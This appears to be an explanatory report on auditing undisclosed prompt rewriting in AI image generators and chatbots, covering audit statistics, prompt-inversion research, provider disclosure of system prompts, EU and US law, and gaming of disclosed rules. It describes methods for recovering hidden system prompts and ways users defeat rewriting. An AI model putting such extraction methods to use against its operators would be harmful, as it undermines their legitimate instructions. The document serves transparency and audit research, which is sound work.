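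The auditor can find out whom the rewriting affects by estimating q separately for accounts in different countries or on different subscription plans, with a reference arm for each region. The auditor should vary the account's location independently of any place named in the prompt. If q were 0.20 in one country and 0.40 in another, 300 pictures per arm in each country would give an estimated difference of 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12.

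The same reasoning works for deletions. Suppose the auditor asks for a smiling nurse and gets a smile in 95% of reference pictures but only 80% of the product's. If the rate without the word "smiling" is 20%, the rewriter removes the word from (0.95 − 0.80)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 20%, of requests.

### Recovering the hidden words

An auditor may also want to know the exact wording of the rewritten prompt. Researchers have developed several ways to infer a prompt from an output, partly because some people sell prompts and others try to steal them.

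*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recovers a prompt from a picture in two stages. A trained model first describes the main subject. A search then varies the wording and style, generates a picture from each candidate prompt, and keeps the prompts whose pictures look most like the original.

In one test with the image generator FLUX.1, this method produced pictures with an average CLIP similarity of 0.958 to their targets, compared with 0.885 for pictures made from prompts by BLIP, an ordinary captioning program. But BLIP's prompts were slightly closer in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.700 compared with 0.683.

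An auditor already knows the user's prompt and needs to find only the missing part. *Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, October 2026) describes a genetic search that does this. It starts with thousands of random ten-token sequences and adds each one to the known prompt. CLIP scores how well the combined text matches the pictures. The search then blends high-scoring sequences, makes small random changes and repeats the process.

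The researchers wanted to find associations that someone had planted in an image model, such as a president who always wears a red tie. They tested six hidden concepts. For each, a language model wrote ten versions of an ordinary prompt that included the concept, and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, made 50 pictures from each version. The search received the ordinary prompt and the pictures, but not the concept.

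Another language model then gave each recovered token 1 point if it clearly described the concept, half a point if it hinted at it and nothing otherwise. The search averaged 0.088, the best of the seven methods tested but still below the 0.1 that one clearly relevant token among ten would score. The most successful case, an elderly person eating noodles, scored 0.209. Zheng and Fang recommend treating the results as "candidate descriptions rather than definitive identifications".

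They did not test the method on a deployed rewriter. Their test pictures resemble the output of one that acts on every request, because a language model had added the concept to each prompt. A rewriter that acted on one request in five would be harder to expose, since most of the pictures would lack the concept. The search also has no reference pictures to compare against, so it may pick out things the model would have drawn anyway. An auditor could try scoring each candidate by how much better it matches the product's pictures than reference pictures, though this still needs testing.

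Recovering prompts from text has gone better, at least when the prompts are short. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write backwards, from an answer to the prompt before it. From a single answer by a small open model, it exactly recovered 65% of user prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens. For answers from Llama 2, it recovered 17%.

Hidden system prompts are harder to recover because they are longer and contain many instructions. Ye, Hu and colleagues tried to recover 500 of them in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), using answers to eight questions for each. The recovered prompts were close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of about 93 out of 100, but only two of the 500 matched exactly. The method also requires the model's weights, which an auditor of a closed product doesn't have.

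More detailed outputs help an auditor work out the rule. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) recovered hidden system messages from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, which a chat website doesn't normally display. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered inputs of up to 17 tokens from a model's raw scores for possible tokens, with no false positives, but their search also needs access to the model's internals.

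Better algorithms won't remove the underlying problem, which is that different prompts can have the same effect. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". In the notation used earlier, if two revised prompts r₁ and r₂ satisfy

M(y|r₁) = M(y|r₂) for every output y

then no number of outputs can show which one the rewriter used. Even near-equivalents such as "smiling" and "happy", like the sunset phrases earlier, could take more pictures to tell apart than anyone can afford.

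The auditor should therefore report a rule instead of a quotation, for example: "For short requests showing one person at work, the product makes smiles more common, as if it added a request for a smile to between 11% and 29% of prompts." This states the trigger, the effect and the uncertainty, and another auditor can test it without knowing the exact words. Saying that the product adds the word "smiling" would require direct evidence, such as a revised prompt returned by the product or added words that appear in the picture, as they did on signs in DALL·E 2's pictures.

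### Spending fewer queries

Much of the cost of an audit comes from prompts that add little information. In *Audit Me If You Can* (January 2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues developed a way to choose more useful prompts for measuring whether a model scored texts less accurately for one group of people than for another.

One method uses small stand-in models that agree with the answers collected so far. It finds the stand-in that implies the largest gap between the groups and the one that implies the smallest. It then queries the real model on the texts where these two disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close.

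On a hate speech detector, the method took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for a sample balanced across groups. When GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the method took 340 queries instead of 1,748. The savings were smaller with a looser tolerance of 0.05, at 80 queries instead of 452 for the detector and 148 instead of 212 for GPT-4.1-mini. The method was less accurate than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries to GPT-4.1-mini.

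The method reduces the number of queries, but retraining the stand-ins takes considerable computing power. It would also need adapting to measure rewriting. Hartmann and colleagues' target models returned a score for each text, whereas an auditor of an image generator needs many pictures to estimate a single rate.

An auditor can narrow down the remaining rules by testing prompts on which they disagree. For example, one candidate rule might be that the rewriter acts on prompts about one person, and another that it acts on prompts under ten words. The prompt "A nurse at work" can't distinguish them because both rules predict a gap. "Four nurses at work" can, because only the second rule predicts one, and so can a long prompt about one nurse, where only the first rule does.

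Prompts chosen this way are deliberately unusual, so the auditor shouldn't use them to estimate how often ordinary users' prompts are rewritten. Estimating that rate requires a separate random sample of realistic prompts.

### What to report

Other people can check a finding only if they know how the auditor reached it. A report on a rewriting rule should include at least the following:

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
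|---|---|---|
| Dates | The time of every request in both arms | The provider may change the product during the audit |
| Accounts | Age, subscription plan, memory settings and previous use | New accounts may lack whatever triggers the rewriting |
| Region | The account's country, the location of the connection and the language | Both rewriting and filtering can depend on location |
| Access surface | The app or API, the model name shown and any settings | The reference arm may run a different model |
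| Raw outputs | Every prompt, answer and picture, including refusals and errors | Others can rescore the outputs or look for a different trait |
| Rejected hypotheses | Every rule tried, with its result and the reason for dropping it | The strength of the surviving evidence depends on how many rules failed |

Volunteers' chats can contain personal information, so the auditor may have to remove it or share the chats only with other researchers. Publishing every test prompt makes the prompts easy for the provider to recognise in the next audit. The auditor can keep some unused prompts private for a later audit and publish them afterwards.

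Auditors are most likely to leave out the rejected hypotheses, because a list of failures makes a report longer and less striking. A reader who sees only the smile rule, with its p-value of 0.00004, would reasonably think the matter settled. That reader should want a second batch of pictures after learning that the auditor also tried 19 other rules, on hats, windows, wedding rings and so on, which all failed.

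## What providers disclose and what rules require

A company can save auditors much of this work by disclosing its rewriting. But disclosure can mean anything from putting a sentence in a developer guide to letting an outside evaluator read internal records. Companies mostly decide for themselves how much to reveal, because few laws deal with prompt rewriting directly.

### Five disclosure levels

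A developer asked DALL·E 3 for an "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees". The revised prompt added mottled seeds, pollen on the bees and wispy clouds. The developer thought the picture was beautiful but "too much", according to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*. The table shows what that developer could do at each disclosure level.

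| Disclosure level | What the developer could do | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | Know that the model may have read different words | Whether this prompt changed, and how |
| Categories of change | Suspect that the rewriter added the clouds, if the list includes "adding detail" | The words added to this prompt |
| Revised prompt for each request | Confirm that the rewriter added the clouds, and try another wording | The rule behind the addition, and any instructions outside the revised prompt |
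| Full instructions | Check whether the rewriter has orders to lengthen short prompts, and notice when those orders change | What the rewriter did to this prompt, and whether it follows its orders |
| Confidential access for auditors | Read the auditor's findings | Whatever the auditor may not publish |

DALL·E 3 returned revised prompts, which forum users used to test ways of preventing revision. One developer first added "Do not revise my prompt", but the prompt was revised anyway. An OpenAI employee then suggested two other wordings. The developer tried both, and the revised prompts showed that only one worked, which would have been hard to tell from the pictures.

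Another user asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background and got a green coin with a dollar sign. The revised prompt showed that the rewriter had changed the request to an emblem of "openness and artificial intelligence".

An auditor would want both the rewriter's full instructions and the revised prompts. A rewriter can turn one prompt into different text each time, so its instructions give only a rough idea of R(r|x). The revised prompt is the particular r that the model received.

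### What companies disclose now

Image tools reveal the most about individual requests. OpenAI's current tool returns the revised prompt to developers, as DALL·E 3 did on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft illustrated the benefits of rewriting with an image of the Seattle skyline made "without prompt transformation", but its customers could not turn rewriting off to make the same comparison.

A switch lets users turn off the rewriting as well as see it. xAI's separate entry point for exact image prompts works as one. Google's Imagen models had a setting, enhancePrompt, that let developers turn rewriting on or off. The wording that OpenAI's employee suggested was only a request, and GPT-4 often did not follow a similar request in Jahani and colleagues' experiment.

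Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that most chatbot companies keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. They cite Microsoft training material that suggests doing the same and gives developers a sample instruction calling the prompt "confidential and permanent". Of the 1,309 system prompts they collected, only 13 came from companies that publish their own chatbots' prompts: nine from Anthropic and four from xAI.

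Anthropic began publishing its chat prompts in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date (Willison, 2024). Users can consult them to understand a puzzling answer. For example, if a parent asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child and Claude won't give a number, the reason may be a rule in Anthropic's prompt of 30 October 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Under that rule, when web search is unavailable, Claude should not give a dose from memory and should send the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor.

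The published text is incomplete. Anthropic withholds some versions of the core prompt, and Willison notes that it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork.

Willison (2026) points out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic also leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. When Willison asked for them, Claude listed 23 tools, including one named "recommend_claude_apps". Its description presumably tells Claude when to recommend Anthropic's own products. Users who worry about commercial steering would probably rather read that description than the published rules on bullet points.

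In the same article, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. That overlooks xAI, whose GitHub page in October 2025 listed a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and for the Grok bot on X. OpenAI and Google publish nothing equivalent for ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI does publish a Model Spec, which explains in general terms how its models should rank instructions from the company, developers and users, but it doesn't contain the instructions that ChatGPT receives.

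Companies reveal even less about text they add during a conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists six reminders that the company may send: one each for images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property, a general system warning, and a reminder for long conversations. Anthropic explains the purpose of only the last and doesn't give the wording of any. It promises that no reminder will loosen Claude's restrictions. A user who suspects that a reminder made an answer more cautious can learn that such reminders exist, but not their wording or whether one was sent.

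### Is the published text the one in use?

Nobody outside a company can directly confirm that its product runs the published prompt, and xAI's collection shows that the published prompt can differ from the one in use. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic material, xAI blamed instructions that included a line about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the collection's published history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

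Neumann and colleagues show that the history did record other edits from that week. On 9 July, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July, it added a similar one. Someone relying on the collection would have seen these edits but not a line that xAI itself blamed.

Outsiders can sometimes find indirect evidence that a product uses a passage from a published prompt. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent wants a fast blue hedgehog on a birthday banner. Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a "comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. The day after the date on that prompt, Willison entered the parent's request and got the same axolotl, described in almost the same words. This is hard to explain unless the example was in the model's prompt or training data. But the test provides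 evidence only for that passage, and few passages affect the output so distinctively.

Comparing published versions can also mislead. Under the prompt for the previous model, Fable 5, Claude had to warn abusive users once before ending a conversation. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no such rule, but Claude described a similar one to Willison and said it came from a separate, unpublished block. If Claude was right, Anthropic had moved the rule out of public view instead of dropping it.

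### What users want

Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people in 19 countries about system prompts. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. More than half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and all spoke fluent English and had used conversational AI. Only 12% had neither known nor suspected that system prompts existed.

Of the respondents, 67.9% wanted insight into system prompts, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% did not want it. The researchers combine the first two groups to report that 89% want some transparency. People in the second group often wanted to see the instructions when the AI was handling sensitive data or giving legal, medical or financial advice, and some wanted to see them after an unexplained refusal.

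Participants then chose when they would like information and in what form. The most popular moments were the first use of a product (60%), after an update (55%) and on demand in the settings (55%). Of the choices of form, 27.0% were for the complete prompt and 22.8% were for a summary of the whole prompt. The researchers described these two figures as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of all choices, since people could choose a different form for each moment. In the settings, 47% of choices were for the complete prompt, while summaries were slightly more popular for first use.

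Most participants wanted transparency, although 73% considered security risks a valid argument against publishing prompts. They cared less about companies' interests, such as protecting a brand.

About 79% of participants wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions. The most popular option, at 20%, was setting preferences without writing the prompt. Some worried that editing the prompt themselves would make the answers worse.

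If this had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 89% would be about six points. A larger concern is that participants read real instructions before answering, including one telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and this may have created some of the interest the survey measured. They also didn't have to give up anything for transparency, such as time or a better answer. The survey asked about companies' standing instructions, so it is only indirect evidence of how people feel when software rewrites their prompts.

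### A prompt as evidence of intent

Two of the survey's three researchers have since warned regulators not to rely too heavily on prompts. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue that a system prompt shows what a developer wants a model to do but is only weak evidence of what it will do, because the same instruction can have different effects in different models, tasks and contexts. A regulator who approved a product because its prompt was well written would be certifying the developer's intent without good evidence of how the product behaves.

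They also describe how a company could cheat by publishing a prompt that tells its model to be neutral and then training the model to behave otherwise. Even an honest company would have trouble showing that it had complied, because people disagree about what "neutral" requires. It could mean presenting both sides of a dispute, or simply avoiding certain words.

This is a good argument against treating a prompt as proof of safety but a weaker one against publishing prompts, and the three researchers don't use it to oppose publication. They note that a record of versions can show who changed an instruction, when and why, and may expose a gap between a company's public promises and its private instructions. WhatsApp's hidden help text exposed such a gap, and users could reasonably object to its instruction not to recommend a regulator, whether or not the chatbot obeyed it.

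The researchers want companies to publish each instruction with evidence that it works, and to repeat the tests after each update. The published text is most useful to an outside auditor as a source of specific predictions. The rule on children's medicines, for example, implies that Claude will behave differently when web search is off, which anyone with an account can check.

### European rules

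The European Union's AI Act does not require a company to tell users that it has rewritten their prompts. Under Article 50, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content in a form that software can detect. A company could meet both duties while rewriting every message its chatbot receives. Article 5 bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only those that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That ban might cover a hidden instruction that steered sick people away from treatment, but not one that added a sunset to an image.

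Regulators can learn more than users can. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give some information to businesses that build on the models. Article 92 lets the European Commission demand access to such a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to help.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to covering prompt rewriting. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, which should include the system prompt. But signing is voluntary, the chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", and the public doesn't automatically see the text. A single product can also have many system prompts, as Anthropic's does, plus reminders and a separate rewriter for images.

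Users may be able to get some of the information used to rewrite their prompts through an older law, the GDPR, which lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The copy should include a saved memory that a user is vegan, for example, which ChatGPT may add to a search query. It would not normally include the general instructions on how to use such memories.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health or elections. In principle, a request could cover revised prompts. However, the duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An image API used mainly by developers is unlikely to qualify. A designated company can also ask to change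 a request that would expose trade secrets.

Article 40 also gives researchers access to data that is already public on these platforms. This could help them audit Grok, which answers many people in public posts on X, but it would not cover private chats, where most prompts and answers are.

### US procurement and consumer protection

US federal law contains no general duty to disclose prompt rewriting either, but a July 2025 executive order requires the language models the government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Few rules depend, as this exception does, on whether a user can see an instruction.

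The order lets companies meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, among other documents. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that agencies should obtain basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, and can ask for more detail, including about system prompts, when they need it. The company gives this information to the agency that buys the model, and users of its public chatbot gain no right to see it.

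The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against some rewriting under its general power to stop deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

How this would apply to prompts depends on the case. A company that rewrote prompts after promising to pass them on unchanged would be at obvious risk, but one that silently added sunsets to skylines probably would not be, since few customers would have chosen differently had they known. The laptop example lies in between. If a chatbot presents its recommendations as impartial while following a hidden instruction to favour the company's own laptop, it could well mislead buyers about something that matters to them. As a partial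 precedent, FTC staff told search engines in 2002 and again in 2013 to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones.

In 2026 the FTC began investigating AI companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The investigation may cover prompt rewriting, because some safeguards consist of hidden instructions, but the FTC has not made a rule on the subject.

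### Terms of service and automated audits

Auditors who don't wait for disclosure may break a company's terms of service. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit extracting outputs automatically and trying to discover the components behind its services. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit using a script or bot unless the user goes through the API or has the company's permission.

Under these terms, an auditor can send thousands of prompts through the API, which usually serves as the baseline for comparison, but needs permission to run the same script on the chat website, where the suspected rewriting takes place. Having volunteers type the prompts by hand avoids the ban on scripts but may still violate the ban on probing how the service works.

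Breaking such terms is less likely to be a crime in the United States than researchers once feared. Christian Sandvig, who helped set out the five audit designs, and other researchers wanted to create false accounts to test websites for discrimination, so they sued the US government over its law against computer hacking. In 2020 a federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely violating a public website's terms would not break that law. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people exceed their authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they are allowed to obtain.

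A company can still sue for breach of contract. hiQ, a firm that collected public profiles from LinkedIn, won early rulings on the hacking law, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. An AI company can also act more quickly by closing the auditor's accounts. That would end a study that has to run both arms for several weeks, and the auditor might have no way to appeal.

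European law gives some researchers more protection. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping its public data. The right to collect this data applies to public data on designated platforms, so the decision doesn't help someone who wants to run a script on a private chat service.

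### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have begun giving selected outsiders much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to what Anthropic employees have. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

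OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could let evaluators see the full text the model received and turn the rewriting off, which black-box auditors would need to do to tell whether the rewriting caused an output. But that depends on the agreed scope. METR is best known for measuring how capable models are and how much they speed up AI research, and an evaluator focused on those questions may never examine how a chatbot recommends laptops.

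Redaction would matter less for some findings than for others. If a company removed the wording of a hidden instruction from a report, readers could not judge the instruction. But an evaluator could confirm that a published prompt matches the one in use, or count the instructions the company leaves out, without quoting confidential text.

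## Whether disclosure lets users game the rewriting

The main argument against publishing a rewriting rule is that some people would use it to defeat the rule's purpose. Search engine companies have long made this argument about autocomplete, and outside researchers have measured how much people manipulated autocomplete while its rules were secret.

### The argument for secrecy

Search engines try to keep slurs, false accusations and advertising out of their suggestions. They mostly hide their methods so that adversaries don't learn enough to get round the filters, according to *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (2020) by Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues at Microsoft, which runs Bing. The researchers explain that a group can push a phrase into the suggestions by searching for it many times, especially on a subject that few other people search for.

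Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, made the argument more forcefully in an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). A court had ordered Google to give competitors data that included a spam score for each page in its index. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," Reid wrote. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate websites and fill them with spam. With the scores, they could pick the sites that Google suspects least. Only competitors would receive the data, but Reid considered a leak realistic.

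The argument for secrecy holds even if secrecy is imperfect. A user who knows a rule can check a plan against it in private, while one who doesn't has to experiment on the live product, which takes time and gives the company a chance to notice. Disclosure is also harder to reverse than secrecy, because a company can't make people forget a rule it has published.

Reid also objected that the order would give Google's competitors the results of decades of work. The spam argument may still be right, but a company can also use it to protect information that wouldn't help spammers.

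### Manipulation despite secret rules

In *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), Wang, Mi and colleagues reported the first large-scale search for manipulated search-engine suggestions. They started with about a million popular search phrases and 900 gambling and drug terms, then fed the resulting suggestions back in as new queries. Over three months of daily runs in 2017, they collected 114 million phrase-suggestion pairs from Google, Bing and Yahoo.

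The first program used only the text to find suggestions that didn't fit the search. For example, Google completed "online backup free download" with "strongvault", the name of a program that installed adware. This step left about a million suspicious pairs. A second program ran those searches and examined the results, on the theory that a manipulator would find it easier to fake searches than to create many reputable web pages about a product.

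The programs found more than 383,000 manipulated suggestions, which made up 0.48% of the suggestions collected from Google, 0.37% from Bing and 0.2% from Yahoo. About one in six of the manipulated suggestions on Google ranked in the top three. Manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 for legitimate ones, although both figures may be too low because the researchers watched for only three months.

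The researchers had no access to search logs, so they could not confirm who had typed what. When they inspected 1,000 flagged pairs by hand, they agreed with the program on about 95% of them. They treated an obscure product that would not normally stand out in the search results as one sign of manipulation, but some of these suggestions may have been merely odd.

The researchers had better evidence from a test in which they paid a company $370 a month to promote a phrase. Its workers searched for the phrase, clicked on the researchers' website and then clicked a link there. The site received an average of only 5.4 visits a day, yet within a month the phrase was Google's top suggestion.

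Manipulation therefore flourished while the filters were secret. The sellers didn't need to know how the filters worked, only that suggestions follow popular searches, which Google had said publicly. A defender of secrecy could argue that the sellers exploited the one part of the system Google had disclosed, and that publishing the filters would have made things worse. The study can't rule this out, because it had no search engine with published filters to compare. It does show that people with a financial motive can learn enough by trial and error to manipulate suggestions.

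Secret rules didn't keep the suggestions accurate either. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, tested 33 queries about people and groups on four search engines, repeating them for a total of 1,117 searches. Together, the engines returned almost one slanderous suggestion per search. Microsoft thanked the organisation behind the test and said it had acted on the suggestions that broke its policies, so in this case outside checking helped the company enforce its own policies.

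### What happens when people learn a rule

Computer scientists call it strategic classification when people change their inputs to get a better result from a rule. In an invented example, 100 people apply for a loan, one with each credit score from 1 to 100. Those who start with 60 or more would repay it. Applicants can pay $20 per point to raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. The loan is worth $210 to each applicant, so nobody will buy more than ten points.

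| Minimum score | Minimum that applicants believe in | Who buys points | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, secret | They have no idea | Nobody | None |
| 60, published | 60 | Those with 50 to 59 | 10 bad loans |
| 70, published | 70 | Those with 60 to 69 | None |
| 70, secret | 60, from an earlier year | Those with 50 to 59 | 10 good borrowers refused |

Secrecy works perfectly if nobody learns anything about the rule. Publishing the same rule leads to ten bad loans. But a lender who expects people to buy points can publish a minimum of 70, which only good borrowers can afford to reach. This eliminates the mistakes, but ten good borrowers now spend a total of $1,100 on points they should not have needed. If the lender keeps the new minimum secret and applicants rely on last year's, those ten borrowers don't know they need more points, and the lender refuses them.

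In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) compare a secret rule with a published one, both designed to withstand gaming. They call the secret rule's additional error the "price of opacity", which is ten percentage points in their example. They argue that people subject to a secret rule try to learn it and game it anyway, and they identify a condition under which the secret rule always has a higher error rate. When that condition holds, they recommend transparency.

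Whether secrecy helps also depends on what people are trying to do. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) considers a decision-maker who chooses rules partly at random. The decision-maker's extra mistakes per decision can shrink towards zero over time if people see the chosen rule before they respond. In some cases they never do if the rule is hidden, because the decision-maker has less control over how people respond. Hiding the random choice works better against pure adversaries, who want to cause mistakes. Most people who send prompts want a good picture or answer, but a few are adversaries, so a company may need to disclose some rules and hide others.

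A rewriter is also a kind of classifier, since it decides which prompts to change. The main difference from a credit-scoring classifier is that users can reword a prompt in seconds, while improving a credit score takes money or effort. A company therefore can't set a standard that only honest users would make the effort to meet. But users can also send many prompts to find out what a rewriter does, which makes a secret rule easier to discover.

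### Gaming that does no harm

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is supposed to measure, and leaves open whether doing so is wrong. Someone who puts a fitness tracker on the dog to earn health points is gaming, but someone who takes up running to earn them is not, because the runner becomes healthier.

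Bambauer and Zarsky sort ways of gaming an algorithm into four types: avoiding it, changing one's conduct, giving it false information, and flooding it with misleading data. A company can respond by keeping the algorithm secret, collecting more data, changing the rule often, or relying on factors that people can't easily alter. Gaming takes time and money, so wealthier and better-educated people are usually better able to do it. Secrecy can widen that gap, since a business can pay $370 a month to have others manipulate a system that ordinary users don't understand.

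Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of gaming. Disclosure causes harmful gaming only if the rule relies on a loose proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know, people can change that proxy and find it worthwhile to do so, and the change leads to a worse decision. An employer that reveals it prefers tall applicants for stacking shelves doesn't risk gaming, because applicants can't make themselves taller, but short applicants can now dispute the policy. If a borrower learns that lenders value prompt payment and starts to pay on time, the change does no harm because it makes them a better borrower.

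Gaming a rule sometimes improves the result. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a job applicant who changes a name on a form to escape racial bias. Similarly, Alsudais found that DALL·E 3's rewriter sometimes added "traditional" to requests for people jogging. A user who knew this could ask for "ordinary running clothes" and get a more realistic picture.

The same technique can be harmful or useful depending on who uses it. Kayser-Bril reports that some companies pay people small sums to run searches that push an unflattering suggestion down the list. This corrects a mistake if the suggestion falsely calls a business a fraud, but it hides a warning if the business really is one.

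### A test for the cost of disclosure

Only some gaming is harmful, and some of that would happen without disclosure. A simple formula for the cost of disclosure takes both points into account:

cost = N × (s₁ − s₀) × h

Here N is the number of people who would misuse the information, s₀ is the share of them who would succeed by probing alone, s₁ is the share who would succeed with the disclosure, and h is the average harm per success. If the disclosure attracts people who would not have tried without it, s₀ is zero for them.

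The benefit has a similar form:

benefit = U × (c₁ − c₀) × v + A

U is the number of users who want to correct an unwanted change. c₀ is the share of them who succeed without the disclosure, c₁ is the share who succeed with it, and v is the value of each correction. A is the value of the problems auditors find because they can check the rule.

Suppose 2,000 people want to defeat a rule, and 10% would succeed by probing the system, while 12% would succeed if the rule's text were published. If each success does $500 of harm, disclosure causes 40 extra successes and $20,000 of extra harm. Someone who ignored probing would attribute all 240 successes to disclosure and put the harm at $120,000.

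Suppose also that 50,000 users want to undo an unwanted change, that disclosure raises the share who manage it from 30% to 50%, and that each correction is worth $1. Users then gain $10,000, so the company should publish only if the auditors' work is worth at least another $10,000. If the published text raised the attackers' success rate to 11% instead of 12%, the cost would fall to $10,000 and disclosure would break even without any auditors. Companies rarely publish figures for any of the quantities in this formula, but a company that claims secrecy is necessary should have to estimate them.

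### Four purposes of rewriting

When a rewriter only adds detail to improve quality, gaming it does almost no harm. A user who defeats an instruction to add scenery gets a plainer picture. Gaming can also help users substantially, as Jahani and colleagues' copying experiment suggests, because those who want an exact picture can work around additions they know about.

A company may still want to stop competitors from copying a good rewriter, but that is an argument about trade secrets and should be debated separately. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalls suspecting that "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse" to avoid that debate.

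OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2 added race and gender when a prompt described a person without specifying them. A user who typed "an elderly white firefighter" therefore avoided the rule. Whether this counts as gaming depends on the rule's purpose.

If the rewriting is meant to fill a gap in the prompt, the user has filled it first. Someone illustrating a family history or an eighteenth-century parliament is better placed than a rewriter to decide who should be in the picture. This would not be gaming under Bambauer and Zarsky's definition either, because the user has told the system the truth about what they want. Someone who falsely described a modern office as a historical scene to switch the rule off would be closer to the person with the dog.

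The rule may instead be meant to change what generated pictures look like as a whole. An agency that overrides it for 10,000 stock photographs of managers could bring back much of the imbalance that OpenAI wanted to reduce, even if each request is reasonable. Some people would also use an override to make demeaning pictures of a group.

For an individual request, the case for letting the user decide is stronger. People can specify someone's race without knowing that a rule exists, so secrecy would prevent few overrides and s₁ − s₀ is very small. A company that worries about demeaning pictures can refuse them under a separate rule, whoever is in them. Concern about the overall balance of pictures is a reason to keep a varied default, which most users will probably leave alone, but a poor reason to hide it from people who need something else.

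The case for secrecy is strongest for safety rules, because some of the people who want to defeat them are adversaries and a single success can do serious harm. If a small chance of disaster accounts for most of the average harm h, even a slight rise in the success rate could outweigh all the benefits of disclosure. The risk also depends on what is disclosed. OpenAI disclosed in its DALL·E 3 system card that it replaced the names of public figures with descriptions, which helps users understand why a picture looks wrong. Disclosing the exact wording of an instruction, or a list of what triggers it, would help an attacker more and an ordinary user less.

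Some safety rules also give users little reason to evade them. Anthropic's published rule against giving a child's dose from memory, for example, protects the parent's own child, so hardly anyone would read it to get around it. Other rules, such as WhatsApp's hidden instruction not to recommend a regulator, may have more to do with the company's interests than with safety. Outsiders can judge this only if they see the text.

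*Commercial steering.* If a chatbot secretly favours the company's own laptops, a user who learns this can defeat the instruction by asking for independent reviews. The company may lose a sale, but the user gets better advice, so h is zero or negative for everyone except the company. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers have private interests, and that outsiders should keep this in mind when examining decision-makers' claims about gaming.

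Sellers are a more serious risk than users. The people who manipulated autocomplete were mostly promoting something, and they would be just as interested in how a chatbot chooses products. If its instructions favoured shops with a certain kind of return policy, shops could advertise one that they didn't honour. A company can reasonably keep secret how it catches such false claims while telling users that it favours its own products.

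### Whether published prompts have led to misuse

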